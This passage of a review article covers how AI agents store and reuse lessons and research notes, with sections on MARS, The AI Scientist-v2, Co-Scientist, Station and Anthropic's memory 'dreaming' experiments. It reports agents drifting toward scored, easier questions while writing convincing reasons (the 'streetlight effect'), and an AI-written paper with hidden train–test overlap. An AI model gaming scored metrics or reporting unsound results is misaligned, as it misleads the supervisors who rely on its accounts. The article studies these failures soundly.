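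Part of the benefit of the links comes from the instructions given with them. Only the agents with links were told to question their lessons, and in the three text games they outperformed the others even in runs where they never opened a source. They opened sources in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. In 43% of the runs where they opened one, the source changed their plan. The extra reading raised the cost per task by 17%.

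A link gives the agent evidence to check, but the lesson itself is still a model's guess. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, suggest storing such guesses as guesses. If an online service keeps timing out, an ordinary agent may record that the service has failed and never try it again, so it never finds out that the fault was temporary. Their system, BeliefMem, stores both explanations with a probability for each. When new evidence of strength $\Delta$ supports an explanation with probability $p$, the probability becomes

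$$p' = \min\big(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\big)$$

An explanation with a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.7 after evidence of strength 0.4, and evidence for a rival explanation cuts it to 0.25. Because of the cap, the agent never records anything as certain. Liao and colleagues report that their system had the best average result among those they tested on ALFWorld and on a set of long conversations. But the probabilities start as the agent's own estimates, so a confident mistake can still enter the store with a high probability.

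Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that raw records of an agent's runs grow without bound as it keeps working, and that an agent can't easily combine parts of different runs to solve a new problem. A store of 50 or 100 solved puzzles was enough for ARC-AGI Stream, which has only six types of puzzle, but most jobs are more varied. WikiTrace's prompt also grows with every run, because it contains all the lessons. Once they no longer fit, the agent will need a way to find the right ones, and Lee and colleagues leave that problem open.

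## The research notes of AI scientist agents

An agent in ALFWorld learns within seconds whether it has finished its chore, but a research agent may wait hours for the result of one experiment. Even a good result doesn't show whether the agent would have learned more from a different experiment. Several groups have built agents that propose ideas, write and run experiments, and report their findings. A scientist supervising such an agent needs to know both what happened in each run and why the agent thought the run was worth the time.

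### Technical know-how and research judgment

*MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that enters machine-learning competitions. (This group, at Google, is not the one that designed AutoManual.) One competition was to detect cancer in tissue images. The table sorts the agent's conclusions from one disappointing experiment. The scores are AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

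| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Idea | Combine the predictions of several image models |
| Code | Average the predictions, giving each model equal weight |
| Result | 0.976 for the combination, 0.982 for one of its models alone |
| Diagnosis | One model had learned much faster than the other, whose weaker predictions diluted the average |
| Rule | Don't simply average models of very different quality |

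The rule matters most for the next experiment, and it depends on the diagnosis. If the combination had failed because of a bug, the agent should have fixed the bug and tried again.

Some of what these agents record is technical know-how. In a program for another competition, on images of artworks, MARS commented that a batch of 48 suits a graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. Anyone can check this by running the program, which will probably crash if the batch is too large. In two other comments, MARS labeled one model "Texture specialist" and the other "Context specialist". These labels give a reason for combining the two models, so they come closer to research judgment.

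Judgment is harder to check than know-how because the agent never sees the results of the experiments it chose not to run. MARS partly separates the two by storing lessons about errors apart from lessons about what makes a solution better.

### The AI Scientist-v2: a record for every experiment

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a broad topic and produces a complete machine-learning paper. The system first writes an idea record with a title, a short hypothesis, related work, planned experiments and risks. It then works through four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations.

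Within each stage, the experiments form a tree, and each new experiment repairs or extends an earlier one. The record of an experiment contains:

- the plan in words and the code
- the error message, if the code failed
- the running time and the scores
- a language model's comments on the run
- the figures, the code that drew them, and a second model's comments on them
- a label, "buggy" or "non-buggy"

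The system uses different parts of this record in later steps. It repairs a failed experiment using the stored error. When it tunes settings or runs ablations, it checks a list of what it has already tried to avoid repeats. A language model chooses which working experiment to extend by comparing scores, training curves and figure quality. At the end of a stage, a model picks the best experiment, and the next stage starts from that one alone.

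Most of these fields hold know-how. The model uses judgment when it chooses which experiment to extend, but the record has no field for its reason. A reader can see which experiment came next and how it scored, but has to guess why the model chose it over the others.

Comparing one of the system's papers with the original idea shows what this leaves out. The hypothesis was that an extra penalty during training would help a network understand new combinations of familiar parts. The plan was to test it on two standard benchmarks, SCAN and COGS, then on machine translation and on converting questions into a formal language. The finished paper reports only tests on made-up arithmetic expressions. The system had limited time for each experiment, so starting with an easy task may have been sensible. But neither the idea record nor the list of fields has a place to note whether the system tried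 the harder tests and failed or never tried them, which a supervisor would want to know.

Yamada and colleagues did not test the system without its records, so nobody knows how much the records contribute. Removing all the records would show little, because the system can't repair a program without its error message. A more useful test would remove only the written comments and keep the code, errors and scores.

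### MARS: lessons from comparing two solutions

MARS also builds a tree of programs, but it distils lessons from them. After each successful run, one model reads the output and reports the training trend, the validation score and whether that score is valid. A second model compares the new solution with the best one so far and explains why it did better or worse. The resulting lesson has a title, a summary of the method, the findings, and a "key lesson" meant to make sense on its own. After an attempt to fix a bug, a model writes a different kind of lesson that explains the error and how to recognise it next time.

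In MARS, another model rejects lessons that duplicate existing ones. The agent sees up to 30 recent lessons when it plans or repairs a solution, and it must cite the number of any lesson it applies. Because MARS chooses these lessons by age, the agent can stop seeing an important early lesson while it still sees a trivial recent one.

These lessons don't determine which branch of the tree the agent works on. MARS makes that choice with a formula from game-playing programs. For each branch it calculates

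$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $Q$ is the branch's average reward so far, $n$ is the number of times the search has entered it, $N$ is the number of visits to the point where the branches split, and $c$ is a constant. The search follows the branch with the highest value, which favours branches that have done well and branches it has rarely tried. The reward for one solution is

$$R = G\left(\frac{t}{L}\right)^{-0.07}$$

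where $G$ is its score on a scale from 0 (the worst solution so far) to 1 (the best), $t$ is its running time and $L$ is the time limit. If two solutions score equally well but one takes an hour and the other four, the faster one earns a reward about 10% higher.

To understand why MARS ran a particular experiment, a supervisor needs both the formula and the lessons the agent cited. The formula explains why the agent returned to that branch, and anyone with the scores can recalculate the result. The cited lessons are supposed to explain what the agent changed there.

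### Do the lessons improve MARS's results?

Chen and colleagues tested MARS on MLE-Bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, allowing 24 hours for each. They ran two other agents, AIDE and AIRA-dojo, on the same hardware. The table shows how often each agent would have won a medal.

| Agent | With Gemini 2.5 Pro | With Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 23.1% | 32.4% |
| AIRA-dojo | 24.4% | 37.8% |
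| MARS | 43.1% | 56.0% |

The other two agents also see notes on earlier designs and their scores, and MARS differs from them in its search formula and how it divides up its code, so these results can't show what the lessons add.

Chen and colleagues report a "drastic performance drop" when they removed the memory from MARS in an ablation on 22 of the easier competitions. They show the drop in a chart but don't state its size in the text. MARS also did worse when a model wrote each lesson from one solution's results without comparing that solution to the best one. Both gaps were wider on samples of ten medium and ten hard competitions.

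The time limit makes this a fairer test than most, but language model costs still differed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MARS used about 28.7 million input tokens per competition, more than twice as many as AIRA-dojo, and cost $60.50 compared with $39.00. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the extra input to the lessons and code modules in the prompt. The experiment also had no version with irrelevant lessons, which would have tested whether the lessons' content mattered.

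The agent's citations provide some evidence about the content of its lessons. The agent used existing lessons in 65.8% of its solutions, and 63.0% of the solution lessons it used came from a different branch of the tree. Chen and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that the agent carries insights from one line of work to another. But random citation could produce a similar figure, because the agent sees recent lessons from every branch. If 20 of the 30 lessons in its prompt came from other branches, an agent that cited lessons at random would take about 67% of them from other branches.

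A citation also doesn't prove that the lesson changed the decision. In the artwork competition, MARS progressed from a small network to a combination of larger models and reached silver-medal level, and Chen and colleagues link the improvements to particular lessons. But the prompt for the first idea rules out combinations of models, and the prompt for later ideas requires a fundamental change and allows heavier designs, so the agent might have made the same progression without any lessons.

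The rule from the cancer competition applies only to simple averages of unequal models. Without that condition, it would have ruled out the best solution for the artworks, which combined models. MARS avoids this danger by starting every competition with an empty store, but it therefore can't benefit from earlier competitions.

### Co-Scientist: a summary of recurring criticisms

The notes in Google's Co-Scientist are more directly about judgment. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a team of Gemini 2.0 agents that proposes hypotheses for human scientists to test in the laboratory. One agent generates hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third ranks them in a tournament of simulated debates. A fourth creates improved versions of the leading hypotheses, and these enter the tournament too.

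A meta-review agent reads the reviews and debates and writes a critique of recurring faults. The system appends this critique to the other agents' prompts for the next round. For example, suppose the goal is to find an existing drug that could treat ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. If 90% of reviews mention that a candidate may not pass from the blood into the brain, the critique should ensure that every later review includes this check.

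The critique repeats the reviewers' opinions, including any mistake they share. A review agent gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. A summary of the reviews done without search would have repeated the error and made it seem more authoritative. The system doesn't run the experiments, so laboratory results can correct the critique only if a scientist adds them.

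Gottweis and colleagues tested whether the critique improves reviews. They took ideas that had received both an ordinary review and a later one guided by the meta-review agent, and used AUC to measure how well each review's score separated correct ideas from incorrect ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Ideas | Ordinary review | Guided review |
|---|---|---|
| 600 ideas from the researchers' own benchmark | 0.521 | 0.597 |
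| 1,680 answers to GPQA science questions | 0.629 | 0.634 |

On the researchers' benchmark, the guided review picked the correct idea in about six out of ten pairs, while the ordinary review was close to chance. The paper gives no margin of error, and without one the gain on GPQA is too small to distinguish from chance. The guided reviews also came later and could draw on the tournament results, so the critique may not account for all of the improvement.

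This test measures reviews, not hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues found that hypotheses received higher tournament ratings as the system ran, across 203 research goals, but the system assigns those ratings itself. Other parts of the system were also working on the hypotheses throughout, so the ratings don't show what the critique contributed.

### Reading one critique

One research goal was to explain a basic mechanism of ALS. The meta-review agent wrote a five-part critique of about three pages, which the table condenses.

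| Part | Main advice |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Show that the proposed mechanism starts the disease and doesn't merely result from it; name the molecules; explain why motor neurons suffer most |
| Experiments | Admit what cells in a dish cannot show; prefer experiments with clear results; plan controls and sample sizes |
| Novelty | Many ideas add little to existing knowledge; don't claim to have found the "key switch" |
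| Assumptions | State every assumption and test them in the order in which the mechanism depends on them |
| General advice | Describe mechanisms in detail; choose feasible experiments; discuss other explanations |

A supervising biologist could use the advice on assumptions to predict which experiment the system will propose. One of the system's hypotheses is that stress chemically alters two proteins in the pores of the cell nucleus, Nup98 and Nup62, and that the altered proteins then hold on to a third protein, TDP-43, which blocks traffic through the pores and damages motor neurons. According to the critique, the first experiment should test whether stress alters Nup98 and Nup62 at all, because if it doesn't, the later steps may not be worth testing. The biologist could check whether the system's later proposals follow this rule for choosing the next experiment.

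The critique also shows a preference for testable ideas. Reviewers had criticised some ideas as too simple and others as too complex to test, and the advice for such cases is to "err on the side of testability". The same preference decided a tournament debate between the nuclear-pore hypothesis and a bolder rival, in which the cell's own response to stress triggers the disease. One simulated expert called the rival "high-risk, high-reward" and chose the pore hypothesis because it was better grounded. The pore hypothesis could be tested with standard experiments and commercially available antibodies.

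A biologist could learn from these two documents that the system tends to choose what it can test soon over what might matter more. That may be the right policy for a small laboratory, but it may also help explain the complaint in the same critique that many ideas were only incremental. Co-Scientist allows a biologist who wants bolder proposals to say so in the research goal or add their own review.

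The critique describes faults as "common" or as present in "many" ideas, but it gives no counts and doesn't name the ideas, so a reader can't tell which fault made a hypothesis lose its place. Much of the advice, such as including controls and replicates, would apply to any project in cell biology, and an experienced researcher could have written it without reading the hypotheses. The demand to explain why motor neurons are affected most is one of the few points specific to ALS.

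It is also unclear whether the advice changed what the system proposed next. Every agent receives the critique, but the one that generates hypotheses uses it selectively, to avoid fitting its ideas too closely to past criticism. Testing the effect would require comparing the next round's hypotheses with and without the critique.

### Passing notes to other agents and projects

Most research agents carry nothing over from one project to the next. *MARS* mentions an exception, ML-Master 2.0, which practised on 407 Kaggle competitions to build up "prior wisdom" before the test. It won medals in 56.4% of the MLE-Bench competitions, almost the same as MARS with Gemini 3 Pro. The two systems ran on different models and hardware, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the prior wisdom helped.

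Agents can also learn from one another's finished reports. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes a server for sharing them, modelled on the websites where scientists post papers before peer review. Each group of agents uploads its report at the end of a project, and other groups can search the server for the reports most similar to their query. Human researchers can read the reports too. Researchers can easily test the effect of the reports by switching off one group's access and leaving its models and tools unchanged.

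*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, a simulated research community of six agents. Each agent chooses its own direction, runs experiments, keeps private notes, and can publish papers for the others to read. Agents leave after at most 150 rounds, half the length of a run. A new agent can take over a departed agent's name and private notes, so Noesis III, for example, inherits all the notes of Noesis I and Noesis II.

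Du and Chung gave the agents the main research question from each of three recent papers but withheld the answers. They split each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts and counted how many the agents rediscovered. They also ran The AI Scientist-v2, with three newer models, and OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, giving both the same total experiment time as Station.

| Research question | Station | Codex | AI Scientist-v2 |
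|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing network plan ahead? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |

On the first question, Codex and The AI Scientist-v2 chose unsuitable things to measure early on, which seems to have held back the rest of their work. The AI Scientist-v2 evidently didn't reconsider that choice, even though it had a detailed record of each experiment.

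Station has two features meant to prevent this. Before an agent starts a line of research, it must write a proposal that explains the direction and its scientific value, and a supervisor agent holds it to that proposal for a fixed period. Every 50 rounds, each agent must also stop and assess its own work, often from the point of view of a human researcher in the field. GPT-5.5 writes all of these assessments, whichever model the agent normally uses.

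When Du and Chung removed both supervision and self-assessment, the share of findings that Station rediscovered on the planning question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, or by about two findings out of 11. They didn't remove the two features separately, and the agents kept their private notes and shared papers in both versions. The experiment therefore shows that the features help together, but not how much each feature or the notes contribute.

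### Reasons a supervisor can check

Station's written assessments can explain why an agent chose its next experiment. In the planning task, the network had to push boxes around a maze. One agent had been studying how the network updates its information about walls and corridors, which never move. During a self-assessment, the agent recognised that this had little to do with planning, so it applied the same method to the boxes to see how a change in their position affects the network's plans. A supervisor who read that assessment would know why the agent switched to the boxes and could judge whether the reason was good.

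Du and Chung counted 92 such assessments on this task. After 71.7% of them, the agent ran experiments in the next ten rounds that deepened or checked its existing work. There is no matching figure for agents that carried on without a pause, and they might have done the same.

The proposals allow a stricter check, because an expert can disagree with them. One of the planning paper's human authors rated 24 proposals that didn't overlap with its findings and gave 18 of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5, commenting that they focused on minor details that would reveal little about the main question. The sample is biased against the agents, since it leaves out every proposal that matched something in the paper. Still, because the agents' reasons were readable, a supervisor could have rejected those 18 proposals before the agents spent any time on them.

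The agents' choices also show a bias that their stated reasons might hide. Du and Chung call it the streetlight effect, after the person who looks for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. In the task on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, the agents often tried to improve the networks' memory, which was scored. They paid less attention to how the networks forget, which was a large part of the original paper but was not scored. An agent can easily write a convincing case for the easier question, so a supervisor should check which questions it keeps avoiding as well as the reasons it gives.

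Sometimes a reader can learn more from the order of the experiments than from any single note. In another task, Station's agents studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait by training on another model's unrelated output. For example, a model can come to prefer cats after training on number sequences written by a model that prefers them. The agents trained small add-on matrices instead of the whole model, and found that the trait transferred best when the matrices were medium-sized. While looking for the reason, they found that a few directions within the early layers carried most of the trait. They then trained only the early layers, which restored the preference in a case where training all the layers had failed.

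Each experiment follows up on a question left open by the last one, so a reader can follow the agents' thinking without a separate explanation. But the agents didn't choose this path entirely on their own, because the task description had suggested that they vary the training settings, remove components and look inside the model.

### When the written conclusion is wrong

A supervisor who reads only the conclusions depends on their accuracy. Yamada and colleagues checked the conclusions of three papers that The AI Scientist-v2 wrote without human editing. They submitted the papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and told the reviewers only that some submissions might come from an AI. One paper, the study of a training penalty, scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance. The researchers then withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers.

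The researchers inspected that paper themselves and found several errors. One caption misinterpreted the validation loss, which measures error on data outside the training set. The text also made a claim about two kinds of network that the paper's own figure contradicted, since one clearly outperformed the other. A reported accuracy of 100% was mainly due to the task being simple, and it fell sharply when the researchers made the task harder.

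The most serious problem was in the code. About 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, although the paper was about how well networks handle new combinations. Suppose 57% of the test questions also appeared in training and the network had memorised all of them. If its accuracy on new questions is $x$, the test would report

$$0.57 + 0.43x$$

A reported accuracy of 80% would then mean the network solved only 53% of the new questions. The actual effect on the paper's results is unknown, but no reader could have discovered the overlap from the text.

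Yamada and colleagues' summary of the three reviews mentions none of these errors. The paper's wording also misled one reviewer about the method. The system had applied its penalty to the network's input embeddings, the numbers that represent each symbol it reads, but the reviewer described a penalty on the hidden state, the network's internal memory. Yamada and colleagues warned that the unclear description could cause this misunderstanding.

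Agents that learn from one another's reports could repeat such errors. An agent that retrieved this paper from a server would conclude that the penalty doesn't help, and it would need to see the code to discover that the test was unsound.

MARS checks for this kind of fault before it writes a lesson. The model that reads each result must mark the score as invalid if validation data appears to have leaked into training, or if the program calculated the wrong measure or used only part of the validation set. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit all 3,611 solution lessons written by Gemini 3 Pro. It judged that 88.3% correctly traced the change in score to a change in the code. At that rate, a prompt with 30 lessons would contain three or four faulty ones. People checked 20 of the lessons and accepted 18.

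The audit can detect an invented result but can't establish a cause. In one lesson that Chen and colleagues present as correct, from a competition on tabular data, a design that processed two kinds of data separately scored 0.28% lower than one that combined them at the start. The agent concluded that combining them early is better for mixed data in general, because separate processing discards useful interactions. The explanation is plausible, but a gap that small could come from a different random seed. MARS also compares each new solution with the best one so far, which may come from another branch and differ in many ways. To confirm the lesson, the agent would have to run both designs several times with everything else held fixed, which would use part of its 24 hours.

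## Memory folders in deployed agents

MARS can start each competition with an empty store because a competition lasts only a day. People use commercial agents on the same codebase or legal case for months, so these agents need a store that lasts as long as the job. Claude keeps its store in a folder of ordinary files. According to Anthropic's *Building agents for financial services*, Claude can create, read, update and delete the files, and developers keep the folder on their own systems.

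OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also saves summaries and longer-lasting entries from earlier sessions as files on the user's computer. It reads standing instructions from a separate file, AGENTS.md, which people usually write. This separation helps a reader distinguish the agent's conclusions from the instructions it was given.

### From transcripts to an index

In November 2026, Anthropic published a set of experiments on agent memory. The company sells the agents it tested, but it reported failures as well as gains. A Korean-language summary by 박 (2026), *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, describes four layers of memory:

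| Layer | What it holds | How Claude uses it in a later session |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The full record of requests, actions and observations | Searches them to check what happened |
| Notes | Observations, rules and plans that Claude judged important | Opens the relevant files |
| Wiki | Pages by topic, with links between them | Follows the links to what it needs |
| Preloaded text | A short summary | Sees it at the start, without searching |

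The notes record lessons from the raw experience in the transcripts. The preloaded text has to stay short because it takes up room in every session, and any mistake in it spreads to all of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, which serves as an index to the rest. Claude may not act on a note even when it is loaded. 机器之心 points out that, according to Claude Code's documentation, Claude follows long instruction files less reliably.

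Notes can also go out of date. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which the facts changed after an agent had recorded them. An agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31.

Anthropic announced its remedy, "dreaming", in May 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as a scheduled process in which agents review earlier sessions and their memory stores for patterns. The idea resembles "sleep-time compute", which researchers at the company Letta and at UC Berkeley proposed as a way for a model to reorganise its information between conversations. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, lists five jobs for dreaming: correcting notes, building wikis, moving valuable notes into the preloaded text, organising memory around a goal, and filling gaps left by earlier sessions.

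According to gu-log's *Claude Needs Sleep Now* (2026), a dream produces a new version of the store, which developers can review and then adopt or discard. The dream doesn't overwrite the original, which matters because repeated rewriting can damage lessons. The dreaming model also rereads the transcripts, so it can check a note against what happened.

### A database task where only the files persist

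Anthropic tested notes on a task from Continual Learning Bench, a benchmark for agents that learn as they work. Claude answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, it sees the correct one and can write a note for later. Every question starts a new session, and only the memory folder persists. 박's summary gives the average reward, which is the benchmark's score for the answers:

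| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |

Each row compares a model with itself on the same task, and only the folder carries over between sessions, so the gain comes from the folder. The averages include the first few questions, when the folder was almost empty, so the benefit on later questions was probably larger.

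The comparison doesn't show that writing lessons caused the gain. Claude could also copy the correct answers into its folder, and Opus 5's notes did include answers to earlier questions. An agent with a plain list of past questions and correct answers might have improved just as much. The runs being compared probably also used different amounts of computing.

The models differed in the kind of notes they wrote, as 机器之心 describes:

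| Model | What its notes contained |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Scattered files of untested guesses about its mistakes |
| Opus 4.7 | One reference document that began to separate checked facts from unconfirmed ones |
| Sonnet 5 | Answers marked as confirmed after grading, and corrections to wrong ones |
| Opus 5 | Mostly rules, how it knew each was right, earlier answers, and warnings about pitfalls |
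| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Tested rules for answering future questions |

Someone who maintains the database could learn more from Opus 5's folder than from Sonnet 4.6's, because a rule recorded with its evidence is easy to check, perhaps with a single query. Sonnet 4.6's list of guesses leaves all the testing to the reader. ExpeL's vote counter did not provide evidence that a reader could check this way.

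### Telling the agent what to save

Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 improved clearly when the researchers told them only in general terms that a memory folder was available. The researchers then tested more specific rules, one at a time. When told to record only failures, both models lost most of the gain from memory.

This result suggests that the content of the notes matters. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, meaningless symbols sometimes worked as well as lessons. Here the agent still had a folder of notes, but most of the benefit disappeared. It isn't clear what the agent missed. The rule may have kept out methods that had worked, or just correct answers that Claude could have copied. It probably also made the notes shorter.

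Sonnet 4.6 needed more instruction. It read its notes before fewer than half of its answers, and it often failed to test its explanations for wrong answers. When the researchers told it to read the folder first and test each explanation, its score nearly doubled. Lorica reports a rise from 0.364 to 0.641 for an unnamed older model, which appears to be the same result. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra testing, which could help even an agent without a folder.

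Anthropic now advises its newest models to write a note when someone asks them to remember something or when something is clearly worth keeping, and to use their own judgment otherwise.

### 413 files or ten

The researchers also had Claude models play *Pokémon Red*, a video game in which the player explores a map, catches creatures and wins badges in contests at gyms. Each model had a folder it could read and edit. The table shows the state of two runs after about 10,000 steps.

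| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory files | 413 | 9, plus a main file called global.md |
| Folders | 225 | 2 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Lorica's count of ten files for the newer model presumably includes global.md.

Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met. The game kept changing, so the files went out of date, and the model spent more and more of its effort on them. Around step 10,000, it started its fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine, and did nothing in the game.

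Fable 5 saved only what the game didn't show it, so it left out the player's money and position, which appear on the screen every turn. Its main file held its current goals, plans for the gym contests, and its own rules for using memory. It kept routes in one of its two folders and strategies in the other. Opus 5.5 took a similar approach, revising a small set of notes as it played, and finished the game.

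The difference in badges doesn't measure the value of good notes, because Fable 5 is a much newer model and would probably have played better with any folder. An earlier Anthropic comparison, described by the blogger qingze, has the same problem. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten files and three badges. The 17 wasted steps are better evidence, because they show directly that a badly kept folder can take time away from the task.

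Fable 5's folder is short enough for a person to read, but a clear note in it may still be wrong. The model once threw seven balls at a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, and missed each time. It then added pauses between its button presses and caught it. The model recorded a rule to change the rhythm after three or more failures.

The pauses may have had nothing to do with the catch. If each ball has a one-in-three chance of success, seven misses in a row would happen about 6% of the time, and the eighth ball would still have a one-in-three chance whatever the rhythm. To test the rule, the agent would have to throw many balls with and without the pauses. A reader unfamiliar with the game could easily mistake this note for a real finding.

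### A false note about Mt. Moon

Another Pokémon run shows the effect one wrong note can have. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with an entrance on the west side and an exit on the east. A ledge near the entrance leads back to the earlier part of the route, and the player can drop down it but not climb back up. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, as a landmark.

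Claude wrongly recorded that the Pokémon Center was east of Mt. Moon, so when it left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and marked the crossing as complete in its notes. A few steps later, it fell down a ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude blamed the fall on having walked too far west and kept its false belief.

The researchers ran a dream on the folder containing this note. Claude compared the note with the transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected folder, Claude went straight back to Mt. Moon and eventually reached Cerulean City on the other side.

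With the uncorrected folder, the agent returned to the earlier route three times. It then wrote that it should stop rather than keep looping, but received an automatic reply to continue. It retreated to Pewter City, the town before the mountain, and never reached Cerulean City.

The two runs are good evidence that Claude acted on the folder's contents. They also show the practical appeal of readable notes, since anyone with a map of the game could have corrected the error by hand. But 机器之心 describes only one run with each folder. The researchers also chose a folder they knew contained a serious mistake, so the runs don't show how often dreaming finds errors that nobody has already noticed.

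Dreaming can correct this kind of error because the transcripts contradict the note. An error like the Magikarp rule would be harder to detect. The transcript would show that Claude changed its rhythm and then caught the Pokémon, so the dreaming model would find no conflict unless it evaluated whether the change led to the catch.

### When a wiki helps

Dreaming can also organise information into a wiki. Anthropic tried this with about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had bought. The test shows how well dreaming organises existing documents, but not whether it draws good lessons from an agent's own past attempts.

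In up to 128 sessions, agents running on Opus 5 explored the files, wrote linked pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the originals. Claude then answered 25 questions about the files. The table shows the share of grading criteria its answers met.

| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 dreaming sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
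| Search and wiki together | 61% |

Adding the wiki to search raised the score by 8 points and saved about 20,000 tokens per question. Used alone, even the largest wiki did worse than searching the originals. These differences are uncertain because there were only 25 questions.

How much a wiki helps depends on the questions. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required facts from several documents, Claude met 87% of the criteria with a wiki and 73% with search alone. In another legal task, where single documents usually contained the answer, the wiki made no clear difference. In a third case, Claude turned 10 documents totaling 115 kilobytes into 68 wiki pages totaling 203 kilobytes, so a person would have had less to read in the originals.

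Several agents writing at once caused a different problem. In a simulated company purchase, they all entered contract terms in one shared table and overwrote one another's work. A legal brief based on the wiki covered only 41 of the 57 required facts. Anthropic advertises that several agents can use its memory product at the same time without overwriting each other, but the experiment shows that overwriting can still happen, at least in some set-ups.

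The researchers then had Claude study the failures, propose better instructions for building the wiki, and rebuild it. Under the new instructions, one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word. The next brief covered all 57 facts. Claude had based the new instructions on failures in this task, so the perfect score doesn't show that they would work as well for another purchase. Still, exact quotations make the wiki easier to check against the contracts.

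Some developers doubt that strong models need this extra layer. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, written for the software company Hatchery, Kumar (2026) reports that dreaming added nothing for strong models that could search their own logs. Hatchery and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in this question. 杨 reports that Anthropic doesn't expect notes to replace searching the transcripts. Anthropic also acknowledges that using dreaming to check every memory continually would take too much computing.

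### Skills outside the folder

Nine times out of ten, Sonnet 5 read its notes before answering, although nobody had told it to. This habit is in the model's weights, so a person reading the folder would not find it. To judge how much such habits matter, researchers need to compare how different models use similar notes.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gave agents a series of 200 coloured-grid puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule came up eight times, often after a long gap and always with new grids, so an agent could reuse the rule but not an old answer. Agents received one penalty point for each example they requested and each wrong answer, and the maximum of 16 for an unsolved puzzle.

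After the series, the agents took a test with new puzzles based on the same 25 rules. To measure what memory contributed, the researchers compared each agent with an identical one whose memory they wiped before every puzzle. If the wiped agent uses an average share $U_0$ of its budget and the other agent uses $U$, the saving from memory is

$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

For example, if memory cuts spending from 20% of the budget to 5%, $S$ is 0.75. The table shows the savings for the small model Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. The first two rows show simple systems that store and reuse material automatically instead of letting the model choose.

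| What carries over | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Examples it has already paid for | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| One program for each rule | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| The agent's own notes | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| The agent's own notes, with expert guidance | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Notes written by GLM, with guidance for both models | 0.34 | |
| Weights trained to imitate GLM | 0.57 | |

Both agents saved less by using their own notes than a simple system saved by replaying old examples. GLM, the agent in Lorica's example of failed retrieval, had stored a rule for every type of puzzle but usually didn't retrieve the right one. Someone reading GLM's notes would have concluded that it had learned all 25 rules and could use them.

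The researchers also ran GPT-6 Luna with the same agent software, prime-agent, and with two other programs, hermes-agent and openclaw. Prime-agent kept notes for later sessions only if the model marked them as "global", which GPT-6 Luna never did. Hermes-agent loaded its stored skills every time a puzzle type returned, but they contained only general advice and had no effect on costs. Openclaw never moved anything into long-term memory. Whether a lesson reaches the agent therefore depends partly on software rules that aren't recorded in the notes.

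The expert guidance was to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples, save it and reuse it. This raised GLM's saving to 0.74, and GPT-6 Luna saved between 0.62 and 0.72 with all three kinds of software. The same guidance did almost nothing for Qwen, so good instructions were enough only for models that could already follow them.

Next, the researchers gave Qwen the more than 100 notes and files that GLM had left. Qwen saved only 0.01 to 0.06 with them when it had no guidance itself. When both models had guidance, Qwen saved 0.34 with GLM's notes, less than half of what GLM saved with them. GLM's notes clearly contained something useful, but Qwen lacked some of the skill needed to use it.

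Training the weights had a broader effect. The researchers trained Qwen to imitate GLM's actions in situations Qwen had encountered. GLM had access to the expert guidance, but Qwen did not. The trained Qwen saved 0.57 on the familiar rules and 0.29 on 100 puzzles with new rules. None of the agents that relied on notes saved a measurable amount on the new rules.

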